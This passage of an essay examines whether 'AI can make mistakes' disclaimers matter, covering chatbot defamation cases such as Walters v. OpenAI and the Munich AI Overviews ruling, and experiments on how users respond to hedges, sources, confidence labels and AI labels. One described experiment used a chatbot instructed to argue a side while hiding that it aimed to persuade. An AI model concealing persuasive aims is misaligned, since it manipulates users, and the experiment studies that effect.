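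Context can show that a statement that looks factual isn't meant as fact. When a satirical magazine says that a minister has sold the navy, readers don't take it as reporting. But labelling a statement as opinion doesn't always have this effect. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to protect statements from defamation claims just because their author calls them opinions. It reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because it implies that the speaker knows facts that support it.

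"AI can make mistakes" seems closer to "in my opinion" than to a satire label. It lowers the stated confidence of an answer but doesn't change its force. Only a statement presented as true can contain a factual mistake, so the usual disclaimer implies that the assistant is making factual claims and that some of them are false. A notice that changed the force would have to say something like "These answers are fiction", and few customers would then ask the assistant about matters such as returns.

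### Walters v. OpenAI

The first court to rule on a chatbot's alleged defamation gave considerable weight to the chatbot's disclaimers. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open the link and that the case was more recent than its information. According to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a summary. The summary falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation.

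Riehl had the actual court complaint and established within about ninety minutes that ChatGPT's summary of it was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 over what ChatGPT had written to Riehl. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. The second was that Walters had not shown fault. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since otherwise nobody could operate a language model, however carefully. Walters had offered no evidence of what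 a reasonable publisher would have done differently. She also classed him as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying partly on an expert for OpenAI whom he hadn't tried to rebut. The third ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no loss, and he had never requested the retraction that Georgia requires before a court can award punitive damages.

The first ground depends heavily on who Riehl was. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what the order calls "flat-out fictional responses". He had seen the general warnings repeatedly and had just received two specific ones about this document. He could compare the summary with the original. He also sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen, so he had more reason than most people to find the accusation odd. Someone who asked ChatGPT about Walters out of curiosity might have had only the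 general warning.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The law firm Benesch reads Cason as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would treat the chatbot's statements as assertions of fact. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls the grounds narrow and lists the circumstances Cason relied on. The narrow reading fits her words better, since she wrote about "a reasonable user like Riehl" and mentioned his experience alongside the warnings. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that courts can learn little from its failure. He also observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that this kind of lawsuit would be pointless if such disclaimers were sufficient by themselves.

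Cason's reasoning also has a gap. He wrote that such a user would not have believed the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it". But a reader who tries to verify a statement has already understood it as a claim of fact, since there is nothing to verify in a joke. Riehl's doubts show that he didn't believe the accusation, which is a good reason to think it did Walters no harm, but they don't show that it wasn't an accusation. This distinction didn't matter to Walters, who had no losses to claim, but it would matter to a removal man whose customer half believed what she read.

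According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested, more broadly, that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". This is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-reader test. The customer who reads "he has a conviction for theft" can't see how the model chose those words, and the sentence would still be an accusation even if it had been chosen at random.

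### The Munich judgment

A year later a German court considered readers who, unlike Riehl, had received no particular warning. Google's AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model and shown above the search results. In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, the overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

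The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and later applied for an injunction. On 28 May, the Munich regional court granted most of their requests in LG München I (2026), ordering Google to stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under German law, a search engine is responsible for such information only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had worded and arranged the answer itself. Above all, it had made claims that none of the linked pages contained, such as that the publishers were connected to certain disreputable companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about somebody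 else.

Google also argued that users could compare the overview with the linked pages and knew that they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but still held Google responsible (paragraph 43). A speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth with further research. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read the cover and never open the magazine. An overview can likewise be understood by itself, and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

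The judges added that Google's argument undermined its own product, because the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone regarded the overviews as unreliable and checked every link. The Hamm court had made a similar point about a clinic's chatbot two weeks earlier.

The overview carried a label saying that AI had produced it, and users could click on three dots to read a further explanation. The court evidently didn't regard either as a warning about errors, so it didn't need to decide what difference a plain warning inside the overview would have made. Its comparison with magazine covers suggests that the answer would depend on what a hurried reader notices.

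The court was also concerned about people in the removal man's position (paragraph 46). The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages for the invented connection, because those pages didn't mention it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

The judgment doesn't directly contradict the Walters ruling. The publishers wanted an injunction, for which German law requires no fault, whereas Walters wanted money and would have lost on fault and damages regardless of the first ground. Riehl had also received warnings about the specific summary he was reading. The Munich ruling is only interim, so the publishers had to make their case plausible, partly with a sworn statement, rather than prove it fully. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal and described the decision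 as "not yet final".

### Two American cases against Google

Neither of the two main American cases against Google has settled whether a disclaimer can stop a statement from counting as a statement of fact. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware over 22 outputs of Google's AI products from August to October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court refused on 24 July 2026. The ruling was a defeat for Google, as news reports said, but the judge, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, took no position on whether such a claim can ultimately succeed.

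For its motion to dismiss only, Google assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that he suffered damages, that Google acted with actual malice, or that anyone else received the statements. Google also mentioned a disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint didn't discuss one. At this stage a Delaware judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true and dismisses the case only if no reasonable reading of them could support a claim, so the effect of the disclaimer can still come up later.

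When it does, Starbuck may have better evidence than Walters had. He alleges that someone approached him in 2025 believing, because of a Google AI product, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If he can prove that, he has a reader who believed the claim. His other evidence of readership is weaker. He relies on the AI's own output, which he says gave 2,843,917 as the number of users shown false statements about him. Google objected that he couldn't describe the AI as routinely wrong about him and then rely on its figure, which seems fair.

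Google did cite its disclaimers in the Illinois case, Keene v. Google. James Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the television series "Black Bird". He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews reported that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company argued in its brief of 12 January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given the accompanying disclaimers.

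Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", and the court found that the parties disagreed about whether any disclaimer had appeared. A judge can't resolve such a dispute on a motion to dismiss. The disclaimer argument therefore didn't end the case, but no court has rejected it. Before the argument can succeed, Google will have to show what was on the screen.

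Keene's complaint quotes one of the overviews as citing its source within the sentence, with the words "according to Wikipedia". The complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If this is right, the reader saw a false attribution that raised confidence in this accusation, alongside a general notice that lowered confidence in everything. Most readers would probably give more weight to the attribution, because it concerned the sentence they were reading.

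Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, alleges that the false overviews continued until late September. He says he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company apologised privately for an unknown error. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, and his complaints to Google are central to that. They also make the disclaimer weaker evidence that Google took care. A general notice that answers may be wrong is reasonable when a company doesn't know which ones are, but it is a poor response to someone who has identified the error.

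### Whether a notice should count

The best argument for giving disclaimers legal effect is that they sometimes work. Riehl read the warnings, doubted the summary and checked it. If courts ignored the warnings a reader saw, they would be judging the words out of context. Courts could also discourage companies from being candid if they treated a warning as an admission that the company knew its product was faulty, which was close to what Walters argued. People also benefit from quick, unchecked answers, provided they know the answers are unchecked.

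But a reader can use a disclaimer sensibly and still harm the person she is reading about. Suppose another removal firm would charge the customer 20 euros more. She thinks a man with a conviction for theft would steal from her one time in five, at a cost of 600 euros. If the accusation is true, hiring him would cost her 120 euros on average, so she should pay for the other firm if the chance that it is true is above 20/120, or one in six. A disclaimer that lowered her belief in the accusation from 90% to 50% would be successful by the standards of calibration, but the innocent man would still lose the work unless it lowered her belief below one in six.

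Appropriate reliance by users is therefore not enough to protect the people an answer is about. A user who overreacts to a false accusation usually loses little, and most of the harm falls on the person accused. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges that concert organisers cancelled his performance after they saw an AI Overview that falsely called him a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* notes that no court has tested his claims. If they are true, even a modest suspicion would have been enough for the organisers to find another musician.

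What companies tell the public can also undermine their disclaimers. Google argued in its Illinois brief that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact. After the Munich ruling, a spokesperson said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews provide accurate information. Both statements can be true, but the second weakens the first. If 95% of a product's answers are right and readers know it, they have good reason to believe an ordinary answer despite the warning. A disclaimer can therefore do less to change how people read an assistant's answers as the assistant becomes more reliable.

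Some terms of service go further than warning about mistakes. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant reportedly described it as being for entertainment. Such a description is meant to change an answer's force as well as its confidence, so that people treat it like a horoscope. This could work only if people encountered the assistant as entertainment. When a company offers an assistant for research or office work, a reasonable reader will judge its answers by that purpose, and probably won't have read the terms.

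A careless developer can put a disclaimer at the bottom of a screen as easily as a careful one can, so if disclaimers were a complete defence, the law would give neither a reason to improve. Cason's worry that nobody could run a language model under strict liability is serious, but it doesn't apply to American damages claims, which already require fault. A developer that tests its model, corrects reported errors and warns its users can present all of this as evidence of care. A disclaimer should count as part of that evidence, and as one of the circumstances that show what a particular reader understood. It shouldn't be enough by itself to establish that a sentence about somebody's criminal record wasn't a statement of fact.

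### Four notices

The outcome of the removal man's case depends on the notice. The shop has a weak defence if the only notice is a blanket line under every answer. That line is the same whether the assistant is giving the shop's opening hours or accusing someone of theft, so it gives the customer no reason to doubt the accusation in particular. In British Columbia, Moffatt's trust in one part of a website over another did not count against him, and a customer who trusts a direct answer over a standing notice is in a similar position. Her position would be close to Riehl's only if there were additional facts about her, such as a history of catching the assistant's errors.

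A notice beside the claim can be much more helpful. The assistant might say, "I found one anonymous review that mentions a theft. It may be about a different man with the same name, and I found no record of a conviction." She now knows what the evidence is and how little it proves. However, her suspicion may stay above one in six, and courts have long held people liable for repeating a damaging rumour even when they present it as a rumour. If a single anonymous review is all the assistant has, it should leave the accusation out. A specific notice is most useful when it corrects a likely confusion. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overviews expressly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company that appeared in similar contexts, which protected the publisher in a way no general warning could.

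An AI's confident "Yes" with a disclaimer below it is like a newspaper headline that the article corrects. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a tabloid had not defamed two actors with a headline and an indecent picture, because the article explained that the picture was fake. The court assumed that an ordinary reader reads the whole article, though one judge warned that readers might miss an explanation tucked away further down. In Kaelin v. Globe Communications (1998), by contrast, an American appeals court let a jury decide whether a tabloid's headline was defamatory. The front page had said the police thought Kato Kaelin, a witness in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, "did it", but the story inside made clear that this meant perjury.

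An assistant's answer is short, so the shop could argue that its customer saw the small print along with the "Yes". But "AI can make mistakes" doesn't contradict "he has a conviction for theft", whereas the tabloid's article in Charleston contradicted the specific impression that the headline gave. The disclaimer only adds that some answers, perhaps including this one, are wrong. An assistant that is unsure about a person should express its doubt at the start of the answer, in place of the "Yes".

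If the customer sends her neighbours a screenshot of the answer, the disclaimer may not be in the picture. A court would then consider what a reasonable neighbour would understand from the picture alone, and a neighbour who sees only the shop's logo and the accusation has had no warning. Even though the shop didn't send the screenshot, American courts can hold the original speaker responsible for repetition that was reasonably to be expected, and people often share screenshots of chats. The customer might be liable as well, although a federal law often protects Americans who merely pass on other people's content online. Where it does, the removal man can sue only the shop, or perhaps the developer of its model, and either would be relying on a disclaimer that never reached the neighbours, the readers who matter most to his business.

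## What users do with hedges, sources, labels and warnings

Judges have had to assume how people treat an AI assistant's answers and the warnings beside them. Researchers can test these assumptions by showing different people the same answers with different hedges, sources, labels or warnings. In their experiments, hedges clearly change what people do, while general warnings and labels that identify an AI often change little. A signal that changes behaviour may still lead people to ignore right answers as well as wrong ones.

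### Doubting, checking and acting

Suppose a furniture shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she has 45 days to return a sofa, when the limit is 30. To avoid being misled, she would normally have to doubt the answer, check it and act on what she finds. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance, and argue that research often confuses them. She may doubt the answer but be in too much of a hurry to check it, or open the returns page and miss the line about the limit. She may also ignore the answer without checking it, which protects her this time but would have made her miss out on a return if the answer had been right.

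The review covers assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. Experiments with such assistants are rare, so most of the 18 studies it tabulates used search tools, quizzes or simulated advice instead. All 18 looked at whether people acted on the answers, but only six looked at whether people checked them and two at whether people doubted them. If a warning doesn't change what people do, a study that records only their final decisions can't show why. They may have missed the warning, or believed it and found checking too much trouble. A bolder warning might help in the first case but not in the second.

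Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Liu, Zhou and others planted plausible false information in an assistant's answers and recorded how 77 people used them. Those who relied on the assistant most tended to copy whole paragraphs, and they accepted false information even when they had hesitated over it.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with commercial chatbots. In about 369,000 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users openly questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them. The true rate of checking may be higher, because the records don't show whether anyone opened a link or looked elsewhere.

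Much of this questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. An average can therefore make users look moderately careful when some question nearly everything and many question very little.

People describe themselves as more careful than they appear in the chat records. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. To verify answers, respondents most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. They seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. The survey doesn't contradict the chat records, since someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say she sometimes checks.

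People don't always make good decisions when an AI can give them the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial by Bean, Payne and others in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in invented medical cases, using either one of three language models or their ordinary resources. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people using ordinary resources. A mark that made users more suspicious of the models would not have solved that problem.

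### Relying less and relying better

A mark can make people rely less on an assistant without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 100 customers and gets 80 answers right. Each customer gains 100 euros by acting on a right answer and loses 300 by acting on a wrong one.

| Mark | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on | Customers' total gain |
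|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 1,800 euros |
| A general warning | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 1,200 euros |
| A hedge on the doubtful answers | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 5,000 euros |

The general warning prevents six mistakes, but it also discourages customers from using 24 right answers and leaves them 600 euros worse off. Counting only the mistakes would make the warning look successful. The hedge works much better because it improves *discrimination*, the ability to treat right and wrong answers differently.

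A warning that reduces reliance on all answers equally can save customers money only if ignoring the assistant would save them even more. If 70 answers were right instead of 80, and customers acted on answers at the same rates, they would lose 1,800 euros without the warning and 1,200 with it. They would lose nothing if they never acted on the assistant's answers.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found both effects in one experiment. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a player describes a piece and an AI, working out of the player's sight, picks one and places it. They asked 210 people to read the exchanges from the player's point of view and say whether they would accept each move. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

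| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

For the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to hedge about half of the wrong moves, which no real assistant could do. For the last, they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance, if at all, at identifying its mistakes in these games. Both sets of hedges made the AI sound about equally unsure. But people who saw the hedges based on the model's uncertainty were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description.

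Each group had only about 42 people, and they said what they would do in the game but didn't play it, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference between the two kinds of hedge is large enough that a shop planning to add "I'm not sure" whenever its model seems uncertain should first check whether those are the answers the model gets wrong.

The description is easier to copy, because an assistant can give one without knowing it has made a mistake. If it writes "I've booked a collection for the grey two-seater", a customer returning a green armchair can see the error herself.

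Models often have a better signal than the one in the puzzle game. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that models' confidence usually has an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its right ones. Hedges based on such a signal will also be attached to many right answers, however well people respond to them.

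### How people respond to hedges

People pay close attention to hedges when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people read the phrase that introduced a model's answer and decided whether to rely on the answer. Only 4% relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But 80% relied on answers that began "I'm pretty certain", far more than for "I'm pretty sure", although a writer might use either phrase.

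Rathi and colleagues gave a similar task to 45 bilingual people for each of three languages. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. They read only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

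To estimate how often people would be misled, Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by how often a strongly worded answer was wrong. For GPT-4o in English, people relied on 66% of such answers and 11% of them were wrong, so about 7% of strongly worded answers would mislead someone. The figure for Japanese was nearly 12%. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That is reasonable for people who saw only the opening words, but a real user also sees the answer and may notice if it is absurd.

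According to the same paper, people tend to rely on a plain answer even more than on one that includes a phrase like "I'm sure". A customer who reads "The warehouse accepts sofas without packaging" is therefore likely to treat it as certain, even if the assistant had no grounds for leaving out "probably".

It is harder to test whether hedges help people reach right answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. Some saw no hedges. For others, half of the replies began with a hedge that was either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

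The first-person hedges made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers were more often right. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A hedge may therefore need to make clear whose doubt it expresses. "It's unclear" could mean that experts disagree, whereas "I'm not sure" means that this particular source may be wrong.

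Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Accuracy could still improve because the AI was no better than a coin toss, so anyone who found a more reliable source gained by agreeing with the AI less. In an exploratory analysis, they attribute the improvement to people following fewer wrong answers. The same random hedges could do harm if the AI were right 95% of the time, because nearly every hedge would cast doubt on a right answer.

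*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people can judge a model's confidence from reading its answers. In experiments with 301 people and three now-old models, including GPT-3.5, participants read the model's explanation for each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

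In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded surer. The researchers then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

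But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could correctly tell from a matched hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. Kim's participants could look for one elsewhere, which may be why doubt helped them. For the same reason, "I'm not sure about the packaging" is more useful to a customer who can ask the warehouse.

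### Explanations and sources

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, but no better at telling which answers were right. The study varied the length of the explanations as well as their hedges. For GPT-3.5, the long version typically had 115 words, the short one 34, and the version that gave only the answer and the model's confidence about nine.

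Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment from 2025, also led by Sunnie Kim, that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the assistant also cited sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues plausibly suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete. For example, a link to a shop's returns policy lets a customer check whether the limit is 45 days, but a paragraph on why shops need time to inspect returned furniture doesn't.

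A link can also reassure people who don't open it. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. Several had come across links to pages that were fake or didn't exist. Eight interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they show that one person may use a source to check an answer while another takes it as proof that somebody has already checked it.

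Assistants also appeal to authority much more often than they give users a way to check it. Of the answers that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% referred to something like research, reports or experts, and 1.33% contained a written web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A program found the references, and it was right in only about two-thirds of the cases a person checked. Adjusting for those errors lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved, so users may have seen more sources than the records contain.

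Users didn't question answers with links any less. They accepted most answers, but in one version of the analysis, which adjusted for platform, topic and other differences, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 73% higher when an answer included a web address, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 86% higher. The links may have given users material to argue with. Sceptical users may also have been more likely to ask for links, and an observational study can't rule this out.

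### Confidence labels

A chatbot's designers can show confidence beside an answer instead of writing it into the text. Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, tested such labels in June 2025 on 5,151 American adults who used AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator, with icons for its sources, or with one of several indicators of high or low confidence, such as "85%" and "30%".

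Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence one averaged 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. The indicator and the correctness of the answer each made a difference of only about 0.15 points. Because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, the experiment measures how strongly an indicator influences people, not whether a well-calibrated one would help them.

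Trust was slightly higher with a verbal confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, but no type of indicator differed significantly from having none. This comparison is less informative because each confidence type combined high and low versions, whose effects would tend to cancel out.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust, while the answer's correctness made a very large one. People who know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator, so the small effects beforehand are better evidence against the indicators than the lack of a detectable effect afterwards.

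People who had seen a high-confidence indicator also lost more trust after learning the truth, an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41 for others. Some of this loss was probably the extra trust that the indicator had produced. The interviews suggest that misplaced confidence could have a stronger effect on regular users. One participant said he would be very angry if a confident answer turned out to be wrong and would probably stop using AI.

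People understand "confidence" differently. Some of the eight interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". An accurate "85%" could therefore lead her to skip checking an answer that might be wrong.

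### General warnings

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is one of the easiest marks for a company to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the marks they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and its standard warning made no significant difference to how they took its advice. In an experiment by Spearing, Gile and others, telling people beforehand that AI was an unreliable source reduced their general trust in it. But it didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they then read, perhaps because people can accept that AI makes mistakes and still believe a particular answer.

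In a 2025 experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a warning with two other methods. The 400 participants worked on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. One group saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, another saw highlighting on the words the model was unsure of, and a third saw advice that implied the answer but left them to work out the last step. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

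The indirect answers show why the two measures can diverge. Extra effort discourages people from copying a wrong answer, but also from using a right one. If the shop's assistant made customers work out the return deadline from the delivery date and the policy, some would notice an error, but others would make an arithmetic mistake or give up.

More specific warnings look more promising. In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail became better at spotting its errors, across three kinds of task. A shop could similarly warn customers that its assistant often gives wrong answers about clearance sofas. Customers who own one would then know to check its answers, and others would have less reason to. But few studies have tested such warnings, and a shop can write one only after learning where its assistant fails.

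*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims that disclaimers can increase trust because people take them as a sign of honesty. In this exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale across all the texts.

The study doesn't establish that disclaimers create overconfidence. It reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, and high average trust is overconfidence only if the texts deserved less trust. Where the disclaimer appeared had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. The idea that disclaimers backfire is based on open comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed to know its limits. These comments are a good reason for a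 larger experiment, but they can't show that disclaimers raise trust on average.

One of the study's results raises doubts about asking people how marks affect them. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and at 3.40 when there was a bold one. Either they misunderstood the question or they remembered a warning they hadn't seen. Either way, a researcher would learn more by watching what participants did.

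### Labels that identify an AI

People can believe a label without it measurably changing how they respond to the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not significantly affect their support for the policy, how accurate they judged the message to be or their willingness to share it.

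*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same with live conversations. In late July 2026, just before the European Union's rule that chatbots must identify themselves took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. The third group's card also stated which position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

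Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller card. The difference between no label and the AI label was too small to matter, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% recalled it. Recall isn't a perfect sign of attention, since 29.5% of the group without a label falsely remembered one, but the gap between the groups is too large for inattention to explain why the label made so little difference.

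Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of each group in their experiment, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to a chatbot. This explanation fits the earlier experiment by Gallegos and colleagues less well. Only 31% of the participants who were given no author thought an AI had written the message, so many readers must have learned something new from the label, yet it still made no difference. Another explanation, which fits both experiments, is that people were judging an argument, and learning that an AI wrote it gave them little reason to think it was bad.

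The fuller card did give them such a reason, because it revealed that the chatbot was selecting its evidence to win them over. People who saw it argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label. The card combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The researchers had also chosen issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive.

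Halving the chatbot's influence isn't necessarily an improvement either. The experiment didn't compare good arguments with bad ones, so people may have become better at resisting weak arguments or just less willing to listen to any. Suppose a shop discloses that its assistant has instructions to offer a discount before accepting a return. A customer may rightly distrust its advice to keep her sofa, but she may also reject a discount that would have suited her.

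Labels that identify an AI, like other marks, can therefore be noticed and still have no effect, at least on persuasion. They may still be useful, since people may want to know what they are talking to for other reasons. But a company can't use high recall of a label as evidence that it protects anyone from a bad answer.

### Promises, policies and suggestions

Most of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded, whether it came with sources, or whether people knew an AI had written it, so they provide little evidence on whether people respond differently to a promise, a policy, a guess and a suggestion. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulated varied whether an answer was binding or official policy. The closest is a 2021 nutrition experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which the cues included framing advice as a suggestion, according to the table.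 Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether people check a claim about a company's policy more carefully than other claims.

The card that revealed the chatbot's aim comes closest to a mark of force, because people learned from it that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and not just inform them. Its large effect suggests that people can use such information. But the card gave them a reason for caution, and they could respond well to that yet badly to a mark that gives them a reason to rely on an answer, such as one showing that a shop will honour it.

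Many participants in Cauble's survey of American taxpayers, described earlier, wrongly expected that following informal guidance would protect a taxpayer from penalties, which makes the survey relevant to backing. It compared different sources of guidance but didn't test whether a clear notice about the sources' legal status would correct the mistake.

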